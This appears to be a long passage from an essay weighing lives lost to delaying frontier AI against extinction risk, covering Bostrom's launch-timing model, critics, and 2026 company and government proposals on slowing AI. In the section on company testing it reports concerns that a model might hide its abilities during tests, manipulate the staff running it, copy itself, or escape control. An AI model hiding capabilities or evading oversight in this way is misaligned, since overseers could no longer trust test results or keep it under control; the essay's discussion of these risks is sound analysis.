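*Deaths from delay = yearly deaths × share averted × share dependent × years of delay*

The share averted is the fraction of all deaths that AI-derived treatments would prevent once in wide use. The share dependent is the fraction of that benefit that requires the systems being slowed, because narrow tools or existing models couldn't provide it. If a year's slowdown makes every such treatment arrive a year late, the total loss is one year of the benefit at its full level, though the resulting deaths may all occur after the slowdown year.

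About 62 million people die each year, which matches Bostrom's figure of 170,000 a day. If the treatments would avert 10% of those deaths and half of that benefit depends on frontier AI, a one-year delay would lead to about 3 million more deaths (62 million × 0.10 × 0.5 × 1). The 10% is a guess. For comparison, cancer kills nearly 10 million people a year, so the 95% cut in cancer deaths that Amodei thought possible in his essay would avert about 15% of all deaths.

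Those 3.1 million deaths equal about 0.04% of the 8.2 billion or so people alive. A year's delay would therefore reduce expected deaths if it lowered the chance that AI kills everyone by more than about 0.04 percentage points, or roughly 1 in 2,600. Even if AI would end all death the moment it arrived, the threshold would be only 0.76 percentage points.

| Share averted | Share dependent | Lives lost to one year's delay | Fall in the chance of extinction that would make up for it |
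|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10% | 0.6 million | 0.008 points |
| 10% | 50% | 3.1 million | 0.04 points |
| 50% | 50% | 15.5 million | 0.19 points |
| 100% | 100% | 62 million | 0.76 points |

The Anthropic safety lead who puts the chance of extinction above 10% should favor a year's slowdown even if they believe it would remove only about 1/260 of the risk. Someone who puts the chance at 1 in 10,000 should oppose the slowdown on these assumptions, because even removing the risk completely would save fewer people than would die from the delay.

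The low thresholds are not evidence that slowing down works. As with the pause on flu research, a delay helps only if people learn something or build better safeguards while it lasts. If rival developers carry on, patients could lose a year of progress and face the same danger. The number of years AI is slowed may also overstate the delay to patients. If a new drug would wait two years for a trial anyway, a six-month slowdown in the AI that discovered it might not delay the drug at all.

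### What a count of deaths misses

Counting deaths gives an 85-year-old's death the same weight as a child's. Suppose a new treatment gives the average patient 15 more years, while extinction would take an average of 40 years from everyone alive. Counting years of life instead of deaths would then lower the threshold from 0.04 to about 0.014 points, which favours caution.

Counting illness as well as deaths would often favour speed. A cure for depression would prevent relatively few deaths but a great deal of misery, and people with Alzheimer's can live for years without recognising their families. Faster AI might also make people richer, which usually makes them healthier. But the formula also ignores AI disasters short of extinction, such as an attack that kills ten million people.

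The count also leaves out future generations. On an impersonal view, losing them would make extinction far worse than 8.2 billion deaths. *Why I reject the longtermist argument against accelerating* disputes this for the case where AI systems replace humanity, because intelligent life from Earth could still spread through the universe. On that account, the loss would be a disaster for the eight billion people now alive but not an astronomical one. The argument depends on whether AI successors would have lives worth having, which nobody knows. It will also do little to reassure someone who cares about human descendants in particular.

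The formula also doesn't distinguish between doing harm and allowing it. Giving extra weight to harm that a developer causes would lower the threshold for a company deciding whether to slow itself down.

### Whether narrow tools would be enough

The share of cures that depend on frontier AI is probably the most disputed number in the formula. If narrow medical tools could supply nearly all the cures, slowing frontier AI would do patients almost no harm.

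Javorsky believes specialised AI models could do most of the work of finding cures. She says they already make up most of the AI that helps patients. Start-ups and universities train these models on carefully chosen data to design drugs, predict side effects or help surgeons see whether they have removed a whole tumour. She thinks the companies building superintelligence are taking credit for what these tools achieve. Demsas notices a similar confusion over the word "cure". When Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind talks about curing cancer, he means using tools such as AlphaFold to speed up drug discovery, while Amodei is relying on models that build better models until one can solve the problem.

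Narrow AI tools can help detect cancer early. Nearly everyone whose breast cancer has not spread survives for five years, but only about a third do once it has spread to distant parts of the body. One trial that Demsas cites found that AI software contributed to a 12% fall in cancers that appear between screenings.

Javorsky also compares the US National Cancer Institute's $7.2 billion budget with the more than $540 billion that companies planned to spend on superintelligence and its infrastructure in 2026. Investors who could not put that money into AI would mostly put it into other businesses, so it would be a mistake to treat it as money taken from patients. The institute's budget also leaves out what drug companies spend on cancer. Her claim that AI is drawing money away from biotechnology start-ups is more plausible, since both compete for the same venture capital.

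Matthew Barnett, a co-founder of Mechanize, a company that aims to automate work with AI, takes the opposite view, that general systems are what would speed up medicine. He and Ege Erdil argued in *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D* (2025) that besides reasoning about problems, researchers run equipment, manage people and fix experiments that go wrong, so an AI able to replace them could do most other jobs as well. Progress in medicine also depends on the rest of the economy, which makes its instruments and computers and pays for its hospitals, and a tool that designs molecules doesn't change any of that.

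Javorsky's own evidence partly supports him. If the delays come from trials, manufacturing and a shortage of laboratories, AI and robots that could run a clinic or build a factory might remove them, though a better tool for designing molecules won't. General models also help with small tasks throughout research. Anthropic's founders say that Claude can cut the time it takes to write a trial report from months to minutes.

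Barnett's argument is weaker as a case against a slowdown. It shows that general AI matters for medicine, but a slowdown at the frontier would leave today's general models available, and doctors and scientists are still far from making full use of them. His argument also gives a reason to doubt that cures will arrive soon, because automating factories and hospitals takes longer than training a model. The systems he describes, which could do nearly any job, are also the ones most likely to be dangerous if they escape human control. Kelsey Piper, a journalist who debated the subject with Demsas, expects AI to transform a great deal but is sceptical about cancer. She thinks language models do best when they can check their answers, and much of cancer research offers no quick way to do that.

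A reasonable estimate of the share of cures that depends on better AI models therefore lies between the extremes, and it should rise with the length of the slowdown. Researchers would still be learning to use existing models during a one-year pause, but after ten years patients could be missing many of the cures that researchers would have found with better ones.

### A patient who would rather wait

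Emma Pierson, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, has more at stake than most critics of rapid AI development. In *I'd Rather Risk Cancer Than See AI Move This Fast* (The Atlantic, June 2026), she writes that she carries a mutation that greatly raises her risk of breast and ovarian cancer. Surgeons removed her ovaries when she was 35. For women with her mutation, the risk of breast cancer reaches one in four by age 40. Her mother, who has the same mutation, developed breast cancer at 45. Amodei mentored Pierson when she was a student, and they both dreamed of using AI to detect cancer.

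She still hopes the next models will disappoint, partly because she doesn't expect AI to cure cancer soon. AI improves fastest where it can practise endlessly and see the result at once, as in chess, but nobody can experiment freely on cancer patients. She also thinks scientists have barely used the AI they already have. Her students describe an analysis in plain English and have AI write the code, so they can work almost as professors do.

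Pierson would welcome more powerful AI if cures were its only result, but she worries about its other effects and about institutions that aren't ready. Her example is the release of Fable 5, whose limits on biology made it less useful for cancer research than older models. A government order barring foreigners from the model then led Anthropic to shut it down altogether. AI Brief's *AI professor argues cancer promise does not justify rushing frontier AI* (2026) reports that she would wait longer for medical advances if that gave society more time to deal with AI's effects on jobs, inequality, surveillance and war.

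Her willingness to wait carries moral weight because she could lose by waiting. But it counts for less than the title suggests, because the less she expects from AI, the less she gives up. Someone in her position who believed Amodei's timeline might choose differently.

A patient could also object that Pierson can accept a delay only for herself. She has had surgery that lowers her risk, and doctors can screen her for breast cancer. A man with pancreatic cancer may have no treatment left to try, and he has not agreed to wait. Like the AIDS activists outside the FDA, he can say that healthy people's caution puts his life at risk. He could add that some of the dangers on her list, such as inequality, are not as bad as dying. Asking him to wait is easier to justify if the delay makes everyone else less likely to die than if it gives governments time to prepare for unemployment.

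That objection is strong against a long slowdown, or one with a vague purpose, but weaker against a short one that makes extinction less likely. A cure that arrives in ten years will come too late for most people who are dying today, with or without a year's delay. Most of the people it would save in 2036 are healthy now and don't know that they will need it. An AI catastrophe would kill them too. Before they know whether they will get sick, most people face both dangers, and many could accept a slightly later cure in exchange for a better chance of being alive to receive it.

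The exceptions are people who are already old or ill and might live just long enough to benefit. For them, a year's delay can mean dying before a cure arrives, while the risk of a catastrophe decades from now hardly affects their own prospects. Anyone who slows AI on behalf of society owes these patients some effort to reduce their loss. Governments could keep existing models and narrow AI tools available to medical researchers and pay for trials of promising drugs that companies have dropped. They could also get hepatitis C drugs to the people who still go without them, which requires no new AI.

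## Bostrom's surgery argument: accepting a risk of extinction to end ageing

In his 2026 paper on when to build superintelligence, Bostrom argues that if it could end ageing, people now alive would gain far more than a few extra years each, and might reasonably accept a much larger risk in return. He compares building it to a bypass operation for a patient with severe heart disease, whereas other writers have compared it to Russian roulette, in which someone who refuses to play is safe. The operation could kill the patient at once, but without it she can expect to live only several more months, and if it works she will have many more years in better health. She could also wait for a more skilful surgeon, but she might die first.

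The paper takes a person-affecting view, so it leaves future generations out.

### Launching now or never

The average person has about 40 years left, since life expectancy worldwide is roughly 73 and the median age is a little over 30. Bostrom supposes that successful superintelligence would give everyone the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, about 0.07% a year. Someone who always faced that rate would live another 1,400 years on average.

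Suppose that launching superintelligence either kills everyone at once, with probability P, or succeeds. Launching is then worth (1 − P) × 1,400 years to the average person, and never launching is worth 40. Launching gives people longer lives on average if

*(1 − P) × 1,400 > 40, so P < 1 − 40/1,400 = 97%*

If success brought only 20 extra years, or 60 instead of 40, the limit would be 1 − 40/60, or 33%.

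The calculation assumes that any launch that doesn't kill everyone ends ageing, but the result depends little on this. If a safe launch had only a 50% chance of ending ageing, and otherwise changed nothing, the limit would still be 94%, because a life without ageing would be so long that even a small chance of it outweighs an ordinary lifetime.

### How long to wait

Most people deciding whether to launch could also launch later. If safety research makes a launch less dangerous over time, they have to decide how long to wait.

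Let m₀ be a person's yearly chance of dying before the launch, which Bostrom sets at 1/40, or 2.5%. Let m₁ be the yearly chance after a successful launch, 1/1,400 or about 0.07%. Waiting one more year then has one cost and two benefits, which we can measure as shares of the 1,400-year prize:

- The person may die during the year and miss a launch that would have worked. This costs m₀(1 − P).
- The risk P falls.
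- She lives through the year before taking the risk. One year is 1/1,400 of the prize, so this is worth m₁.

Waiting therefore pays as long as

*yearly fall in P > m₀(1 − P) − m₁*

Suppose P starts at 50% and falls continuously at 10% a year. At first, waiting reduces the risk at a rate of 5 percentage points a year, while deaths during the wait offset only about 1.2 points of that gain. As P falls, each year of waiting removes less risk, and more of the people who die while waiting would have survived the launch. The gain and the loss are equal when 0.1P = 0.025(1 − P) − 0.0007, which gives P = 19.4%. P reaches that level after about nine and a half years. Waiting that long raises average life expectancy from 700 years to about 900, although about 21% of the people alive at the start would die before the launch.

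The appendix to Bostrom's paper gives the same result as a formula, where P₀ is the starting risk and r is the continuous rate at which it falls:

*waiting time = (1/r) × ln[P₀(m₀ + r)/(m₀ − m₁)]*

He takes "10% a year" to mean that the risk is 10% lower after each full year, which makes r about 0.105. His answer is therefore 9.4 years, with a launch at a risk of 18.6%. These are some of Bostrom's other results:

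| Share of the remaining risk removed each year | Starting risk 5% | 20% | 50% | 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now | 14.3 years |
| 10% | Launch now | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |
| 90% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years |

Long waits make sense only when the risk is high and safety research moves at a moderate pace. If research is very slow, people die waiting for little improvement in safety, and if it is very fast, the launch soon becomes safe enough.

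### A death rate three times too high

About 0.76% of the world's people die each year, so the model's 2.5% is about three times too high. People can still have an average of 40 years left at the lower rate because they don't die at a steady rate. Much of the world's population is young, so most deaths among people now alive will come decades from now. By assuming a constant rate, the model places many of those deaths in the next few years.

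The 97% limit doesn't change, because it depends only on the 40 years in total. But the model overstates the deaths from a short delay by a factor of about three. With a death rate of 0.76% and risk falling by 10% a year, the best time to launch is when the risk reaches about 6%, instead of 19%. The best wait grows from 8 months to about 11 years if the risk starts at 20%, and from 9.4 years to about 20 if it starts at 50%. The true waits would be somewhat shorter, because today's population would be older by then and dying at a higher rate, but the 8-month wait would still become most of a decade.

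Bostrom could reply that waiting has other dangers besides disease and ageing. Discussing the paper online, he mentioned a large nuclear war, an engineered pandemic and a global breakdown of order. But to raise the yearly death rate to 2.5%, such disasters would have to kill about 140 million people a year on average.

### What distant years are worth

In the simple model, a year of life a thousand years from now counts as much as next year. Bostrom then applies a 3% discount rate, so each year counts for about 3% less than the one before it. This shrinks the 1,400 years to the equivalent of about 33 years today, and the ordinary 40 years to about 18. By his formulas, the highest risk worth taking in a choice between now and never falls from 97% to 44%. The 97% figure therefore depends on caring as much about the distant future as about next year, which many people don't.

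Life after a successful launch might be better as well as longer. If it were twice as good, the 44% limit would rise to 72%. When people can wait, a better future raises the limit only so far, because it also gives them more reason to make sure they reach it. With a 3% discount rate and risk falling by 10% a year, they should wait whenever the risk is above about 34%, however good the future is.

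Extra years may also be worth less to someone who already has many. Bostrom observes that few people would toss a coin to decide between doubling their remaining lifespan and dying immediately. He uses a measure of this reluctance from health economics. At his middle value for it, a person would still accept up to a 40% chance of immediate death to double the time she has left, after discounting, which seems a high risk for someone in good health to take.

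The table adds these changes one at a time, with risk falling by 10% a year:

| Assumption | Best wait if the risk starts at 20% | If it starts at 50% |
|---|---|---|
| All years count equally | 8 months | 9.4 years |
| Future years count 3% less each year | 2.6 years | 11.3 years |
| Life after the launch is also twice as good | None | 6.7 years |
| Extra years are also worth less and less | 1.1 years | 8.4 years |

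All four rows use the high death rate, so a more realistic one would lengthen the waits.

The economist Charles Jones studied a related choice in *The A.I. Dilemma* (2024). As Bostrom summarises it, AI speeds up economic growth but carries a constant yearly risk of extinction, and a planner decides how long to keep using it. That decision depends heavily on how quickly extra consumption becomes less valuable as people get richer. The planner accepts a much greater total risk if AI reduces mortality as well as raising incomes.

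An argument for taking a very large risk has to rely on AI's medical benefits, because wealth alone would rarely be enough. Suppose, using invented figures, that AI would make people ten times richer, and that this would make each year of life 15% better. They should accept at most a 13% chance of death in exchange, because they have to be alive to enjoy the money. If AI also doubled the years they had left, the limit would rise to 57%.

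### A short pause at the end

Safety research may not progress at a steady rate. Before superintelligence exists, researchers can study only weaker systems. After developers build it, but before they release it widely, researchers can study the system itself and use it in their work. Bostrom expects a burst of progress at that stage, followed by diminishing returns.

In his scenarios, the risk falls at a rate of 70% a year for about the first four months, 25% a year for the next year, and 5% or 10% a year for the five years after that. The first 16 months cut the risk almost in half. At the 5% rate, the next five years remove only about a quarter of what remains. If the risk is 20% when the system is ready, the best pause therefore lasts about 16 months, until the fast progress ends.

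Bostrom also considers a system that is five years away. If developers could build it immediately, with the same 20% risk, it would be best for them to do so and then pause for the same 16 months, an approach he sums up as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". They would still launch 3.7 years earlier than on the original schedule without a pause.

This advice depends on the burst of progress, which is plausible, but he has no measurements of it. It also assumes that the finished system is harmless while researchers study it. If it could escape or someone could steal it, much of the danger would come before the official launch.

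Tests could help developers decide when to end the pause. Bostrom models a developer who does not know at first whether the risk is 1%, 99% or one of five levels in between. The developer tests the system each time research has cut the risk by another fifth, and the chance of failing a test equals the current risk. A system with a 20% chance of killing everyone would pass four tests out of five, so the developer can use the tests to identify very dangerous systems but can hardly distinguish a 10% risk from a 20% one.

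In one scenario, testing lengthens the average wait from 3.9 years to about 5 and reduces the average risk at launch from 22.9% to 20.6%. In another, testing shortens the wait from 6.3 years to 4.2 and slightly raises the risk, because developers launch sooner after good results. Bostrom adds that tests are useful only if the people in charge are willing to delay launch when a system fails.

### A pause at the beginning

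In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, Gan (2026), an economist at Texas A&M University, studies a plan to do the safety work first. Gan asks whether a regulator could guarantee both that the monthly risk of catastrophe stays under a ceiling of about 1% and that no stage of AI development arrives more than 12 months late, so that a rival can't take the lead. Catastrophe here means an irreversible loss of human control.

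The model starts when AI can fully automate software engineering and ends when it outperforms top human experts at virtually all intellectual work. This takes 18 months at full speed, and the permitted delay gives the company 30. Without more safety research, the final system would be 57 times as dangerous as the ceiling allows, so researchers would have to halve the danger almost six times. Each halving would take about 2.9 months using all of the company's computing power, for a total of roughly 17 months. Both promises can be kept only if safety research is at least 57% as productive as Gan assumes, and the true threshold is higher because the company also needs some of the 30 months to develop the system.

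In Gan's plan, the company first devotes all its computing power to safety, then follows its original development schedule, but later. Computing power quadruples each year, so a company that starts a year late needs only an eighth of its computers, instead of half, to keep to that schedule, and can use the rest for more safety research. Even if safety research is only just productive enough for this plan, the risk of catastrophe is 8%, compared with 75% at full speed. Customers lose 13% of the value of five years of AI services.

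Gan and Bostrom agree that research on later systems may be more productive. But in Gan's model, a powerful system is dangerous for as long as it exists, and a late pause can't make up for danger people have already faced. The best time to pause depends on how dangerous the unfinished systems are and how much more researchers learn from later ones, and nobody has measured either.

Gan doesn't count the patients who would die during the delay. Even a full year of the world's deaths is small compared with a 67-point fall in the risk of catastrophe, if most such catastrophes would kill nearly everyone. But the risk figures are based on the judgements of a forecasting group, the AI Futures Project, and the true reduction could be far smaller.

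### Why the old and the young disagree

A single average hides large differences between people. A healthy 20-year-old in a rich country already has the death rate that a successful launch would give everyone. In Bostrom's basic model, which counts only length of life, she gains nothing from launching this year instead of next, so waiting is better for her as long as the risk is still falling.

Suppose an 85-year-old has a 10% chance of dying this year. If the launch risk falls by 10% a year, his best time to launch is when the risk has fallen to about 48%. For a patient with cancer who can expect to live only one more year, the best time is when the risk is about 90%. These two people could agree on every fact about AI and still want very different launch dates.

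Bostrom also considers giving extra weight to people who are worse off. He argues that this favours an earlier launch, because people who are old, ill or poor have less to lose and can't wait as long. But a launch could deprive a young person of 60 years of life, and on what Bostrom calls the "full cup" view, people who have already had a full life have a weaker claim to more. He accepts that this view would favour much longer waits.

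Bostrom rejects the view that extra years are worth less in old age, partly because of a study of hospital patients aged 80 or over. More than two-thirds of them would give up at most one month of a year of life for excellent health. This is good evidence that old people value their lives, but it does not show that a 20-year-old should risk her life to extend theirs. Bostrom's stronger argument is that extra years may seem less valuable at 80 because they usually bring illness and loneliness, and a treatment that restored youth would change that.

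Many people also care about what happens to others. A grandmother might want a later launch for her grandchildren's sake, and her grandchildren might want an earlier one for hers. Bostrom thinks these concerns roughly cancel out.

### Killing 97% of people so that 3% can live

In a footnote, Bostrom says that P could also stand for the share of humanity that a launch is expected to kill. The simple calculation would then approve of killing 97% of people for certain so that the other 3% could live for 1,400 years, which most people would call mass murder. It would approve because a randomly chosen person would have a 3% chance of 1,400 years, an average of 42 years, which is more than the 40 expected without a launch.

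Murdering 97% of humanity might even be better than the gamble in Bostrom's simple model, which carries a 97% chance of extinction. The gamble would probably leave nobody alive, while the mass murder would leave about 250 million people who could rebuild and have children. Anyone who cares even slightly about future generations therefore has a reason to prefer the mass murder, all else being equal. If the mass murder is plainly wrong, it's hard to see how the gamble could be acceptable.

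Bostrom has replied that the simple model was meant to show only that life expectancy would rise, not that a 97% risk is acceptable. His later models include some of what it leaves out. He also says that actively killing people may be different from allowing technology to advance, and that some people object to very unequal outcomes even when everyone started with the same chances.

The point about inequality is good, since a shared risk doesn't sacrifice some people for others. The distinction between killing and allowing progress is less helpful to a company that launches a system knowing it may kill everyone, since the company would be causing those deaths. The later models don't remove the problem either. In the last row of the table above, where the risk starts at 50% and falls by 10% a year, people launch at a risk of about 21%, which amounts to 1.7 billion expected deaths.

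### The people who would never be born

Bostrom doesn't claim that the person-affecting view is correct, but he thinks it may be one part of a more complicated morality and that it is useful to work out its consequences separately. An impersonal view can lead to a very different answer. In 2003 he argued that even very long delays could be worthwhile if they made extinction less likely.

The waiting rule can give very different answers on the two views. On a purely impersonal view, where only humanity's survival matters, the drawback of waiting is the chance that something else destroys humanity first. Suppose that chance is 0.1% a year, and that a successful launch would remove it. If the launch risk starts at 50% and falls by 10% a year, the best wait is about 38 years, by which time the risk is below 1%. Bostrom's answer on the person-affecting view was 9.4 years.

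The impersonal view matters even if people adopt it only partly. A reader of the version Bostrom posted online calculated what would happen if people gave up 10% of their own life expectancy for the sake of future generations. With a starting risk of 20%, falling by 10% a year, the wait grows from 8 months to 11 years. Many people would probably accept the resulting drop in life expectancy, from 1,120 years to 1,008, to cut the risk of extinction from about 19% to 6%.

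Another critic of the paper objected that, by the same reasoning, every earlier generation should have gambled humanity's survival on a tiny chance of immortality. In the simple model, a tiny chance isn't enough, because a gamble on living 1,400 years is better than living 40 only if the chance of success is at least 3%. But an earlier generation with a 5% chance would have had reason to gamble, and if it had failed, nobody alive today would exist.

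In reply, a defender of the person-affecting view cited falling birth rates and rising carbon emissions as evidence that most people care much more about their living relatives than about distant descendants. That may be true, but people can put their families first and still think the end of humanity would be a terrible loss.

### Disagreement about the risk

The models can't be used to estimate how dangerous superintelligence is or how quickly research can make it safer. In Bostrom's basic model, with a starting risk of 50%, the best choice is to launch now if research removes 1% of the remaining risk each year, but to wait 9.4 years if it removes 10%. A surgeon can tell a patient how many people have survived a bypass operation, but there is no such record for superintelligence because nobody has launched one.

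Yudkowsky and Soares called their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Bostrom replies that "if nobody builds it, everyone dies" as well, since people now alive will otherwise die of something else. This is true of each person but not of humanity, and it doesn't give anyone who agrees with them about the risk a reason to launch superintelligence. Under Bostrom's own model, if the risk is 99% and never falls, the best choice is never to launch. If it falls by 10% a year, the best choice is to wait about 16 years. Yudkowsky and Soares want a treaty with no end date, though Bostrom reads them as willing to build superintelligence after a very long delay.

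Superintelligence could also lead to something worse than death. One reader worried that powerful people would use it to dominate everyone else forever. Suppose a launch had a 50% chance of giving people 1,400 good years and a 48% chance of giving them 1,400 years of misery, with each year as bad as a good year is good. On average, the launch would be worth 28 good years, so people would do better to keep their 40. On the other hand, Bostrom points out that a superintelligence with the wrong goals might not kill everyone, which would lower the probability of death.

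### An operation without consent

A heart patient can refuse surgery, but nobody could refuse the launch of superintelligence. *Mohr v. Williams* held that even a skilful operation was wrongful without the patient's consent, and the launch would also affect people who aren't ill. Olle Häggström, at 58, would have more reason than a 20-year-old to want an early launch, yet he worries that Amodei's decisions could shorten his life. Even if the gamble improved everyone's expected prospects, someone would still need the right to take it for people who object.

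Jan Kulveit, who works on AI safety, objects that the paper leaves out the patient's own preferences. People may want to see their children happy, to have the world continue, or to live in a world they understand, and life expectancy measures none of these. Bostrom agrees that people have such preferences. He says the patient would make the final decision about surgery, but someone else can still work out the odds to help her choose. He also expects that the processes that determine the future of AI will not be "morally optimal or maximally legitimate". His reply is a fair defence of doing the calculation, but it doesn't show that anyone is entitled to act on the result.

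Bostrom says his analysis "does not on its own imply" any particular policy. Nobody controls the launch date, and trying to delay it could make things worse: a pause might come too early to be useful, move the work to less careful developers, or become permanent. Of the pauses he considers, he finds it relatively attractive for a leading company to pause and use its lead to work on safety, because the pause ends when a competitor catches up. But he thinks the leading companies are now only months apart, so it would be short.

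Kulveit expects people to quote the surgery comparison as an argument for speed anyway, and Bostrom admits this is plausible. The comparison is most convincing when the surgeon has nothing to gain from operating, but AI companies have much to gain from launching.

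## The 2026 dispute over slowing AI: companies and governments as deciders

Bostrom's calculations do not settle who would have the right to launch superintelligence. For now, AI companies mostly decide for themselves how fast to build more capable systems. In September 2026 the heads of several leading companies said that progress should be slower. Amodei asked the US government to help the companies slow down together, but President Trump refused.

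### Companies ask for help in slowing down

In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out the safeguards its models need as they become more capable. The new version dropped the company's pledge to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. Semafor reported at the time that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor, so the risk it would accept now depended partly on what its rivals were doing.

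In July, 1,134 employees of AI companies signed a letter asking the government to build ways to control the pace of AI development (Stanciuc, 2026, *Trump rejects AI slowdown days after CEOs called for it*). The companies could have slowed down without the government, but each would have had to act alone.

Amodei's September essay asked for something similar. Besides the attack on Hugging Face, his reason was recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help to build more capable successors. Amodei wrote that this had begun across the industry and could outrun people's ability to understand and control the results. He proposed three steps:

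1. Each company gives outside evaluators the same access as its employees.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress.
3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones.

Anthropic immediately committed itself to the first step. Amodei did not propose to stop training models. He thought a pause in 2023 would have achieved little, because studying the models of that time was like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Researchers can learn much more from today's models, and he believes an extra year or two would let them greatly reduce the risk.

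An agreement between companies to slow down might be illegal, though. Competition law generally forbids rivals from agreeing to hold back products, because such agreements usually harm customers. Amodei therefore asked for a limited exemption.

Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed the same day and promised to admit evaluators too. Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis also supported the idea. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had already been discussing a new industry body to set safety standards, according to the Greek report *Ο Τραμπ κόντρα στην έκκληση των ηγετών τεχνολογίας για επιβράδυνση της AI* (Reporter.gr).

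### Trump's refusal and China's suspicion

When reporters asked Trump about the proposal that weekend, he replied that "whoever wins with AI wins" and complained that "negative forces" were warning about things that won't happen. The Czech news site iDNES.cz reported in *Jsem dostatečná pojistka proti nevyzpytatelné umělé inteligenci, prohlásil Trump* that he then wrote that the only safeguard AI needs is a strong, smart president, and that the United States has one. Garekar (2026), in *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown*, attributes his refusal to his view of AI as a contest with China, and describes Congress as divided and inactive.

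At the end of September, Trump and six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which calls for internal controls and outside auditors. The accord is voluntary and no court can enforce it, so each company still judges its own risks. But because the companies made their promises publicly, it is harder for them to break those promises unnoticed.

The Global Times, a newspaper run by the Chinese Communist Party, called Amodei's plan an attempt to hold back China's AI and keep an American monopoly, according to Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*. The complaint has some basis, since Amodei wants to cooperate with China on safety while keeping American controls on exports to it. But the two governments agreed in September to set up a hotline for reporting AI incidents.

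### Two proposals on the same day

On 30 November Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, set out five principles for a law. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026) describes what they would require:

1. Companies assess the risks before they train an advanced model or use it internally.
2. Independent testers examine the model, and the government can block it if it is unsafe.
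3. Outside evaluators work inside the companies.
4. Companies wait, possibly for 60 to 90 days, before using a powerful new model to develop its successor.
5. Companies meet safety thresholds before they build more capable models.

Anthropic also delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. The delay is small compared with the recent acceleration. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reports that METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, found that Anthropic was improving its models at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. Even if all progress stopped for six weeks, the other 46 weeks of the year would bring about as much progress as 92 weeks at the old speed.

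OpenAI published its own proposal within hours. Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, called for limits on how far AI may surpass people, and for developers to prove their safeguards are adequate before crossing each threshold. They wrote that they would "rather never build superintelligence" than give up humanity's control over its future, according to Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026).

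They want to set the thresholds partly by perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. Lower scores are better, and a model that always gave the correct next word a one-in-ten probability would score 10. Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas* reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has admitted the measure is hard to compare between companies. Perplexity also misses improvements from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning.

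The two proposals differ most over who decides. Amodei wants a law that lets the government block a model, while OpenAI wants the companies to agree on standards and names nobody to check that they comply. Leaving the standards to the companies fits badly with Altman's own view that "society will have to decide" how much smarter than people AI should become, quoted in NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026). In June, OpenAI had also said that safety frameworks should come from "democratic institutions" (Fortune, 2026).

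Some critics think even Amodei's law would be too weak. Andrew Yoon of CivAI, an AI safety non-profit, says the waiting periods are too short to prevent a dramatic acceleration. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar have a bill that would permanently ban superintelligence and pause advanced AI development until Congress passes comprehensive rules.

### How a company accepts a risk

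*Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything* (Häggström, 2025) describes the first version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, from 2023. The company tested each model in four areas: cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, persuasion, and acting on its own. It rated the danger in each area as low, medium, high or critical, and the model's overall rating was the highest of the four. OpenAI then used its own rules to determine whether it could release the model.

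The other leading companies' systems differ in detail, but in each one the company sets the thresholds, judges whether a model has reached them, and gives the final approval. None of these steps requires the agreement of people outside the company who might be harmed.

Häggström accepts that no model tested this way had caused a society-wide disaster, but he doubts that the tests will work on more dangerous systems. Testers can't try every situation a model will meet once millions of people use it. A capable model might also hide its abilities during a test, so the company would need to know the model was honest before trusting the result. Testing also requires staff to run the model, which is dangerous if the model is good at manipulating people.

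Companies have released models despite uncertain test results. OpenAI's report on GPT-4 concluded that the model was "probably not yet capable of" copying itself and gathering resources on its own, and called for further research, but the company released the model anyway. Häggström compares this with the first nuclear test in 1945. Physicists thought it very unlikely that the explosion would ignite the atmosphere, but a report by three of them called more work on the question "highly desirable".

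Outside evaluators could make it harder for a company to overlook bad results. Amodei bases the idea on banking, where supervisors sometimes work alongside a bank's employees. The evaluators would check whether the company keeps its safety promises, report incidents, and examine how models are trained as well as the finished models. METR has already reviewed Anthropic's internal data and interviewed its staff. But Zvi Mowshowitz writes in his AI newsletter, thezvi, that companies have not given evaluators the full access they promised, partly to protect their intellectual property. Even if evaluators warn that a model is dangerous, they may have no power to stop its release.

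### A taxi driver who asks first

Häggström imagines a family in a taxi approaching a bridge that has begun to lift for a ship. The driver offers to jump the gap, which would save five minutes but carry a 1% chance of killing everyone in the car. Any sensible family would refuse, but the driver at least asks. Häggström says that Altman, when deciding whether to release GPT-5, had asked few or none of the eight billion people he might be putting at risk.

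The passengers also know the odds, whereas nobody has a reliable estimate of the risk from AI. Häggström thinks this makes Altman's duty to hold back even stronger than the driver's. He accepts that GPT-5 might do far more good than saving five minutes, but thinks the number of lives at stake outweighs this.

A patient might still object to the comparison. If one of the passengers were bleeding to death and the hospital were across the bridge, getting there five minutes sooner could save her life, and the family might agree to jump. That would justify a risk to the people in the car who had agreed to it, but not to everyone on the ship.

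Häggström does not ask for each person's individual consent. He wants elections in which AI risk is a central issue and voters understand it.

### The Faust parameter

The computer scientist Scott Aaronson has proposed the term "Faust parameter" for the highest probability of extinction that a person would accept in exchange for AI's benefits. The name refers to the scholar in the German legend who trades his soul to the devil. Häggström reports that Aaronson put his own at 2%. Aaronson argued that AI might save people from other threats to humanity.

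With eight billion people alive, a 2% chance of extinction means 160 million expected deaths. Häggström does not give his own parameter, but says it is far below the current risk, which he judges to be well into double digits. Even a one in a million chance would mean 8,000 expected deaths, although he is wary of relying on expected values for tiny probabilities of enormous losses.

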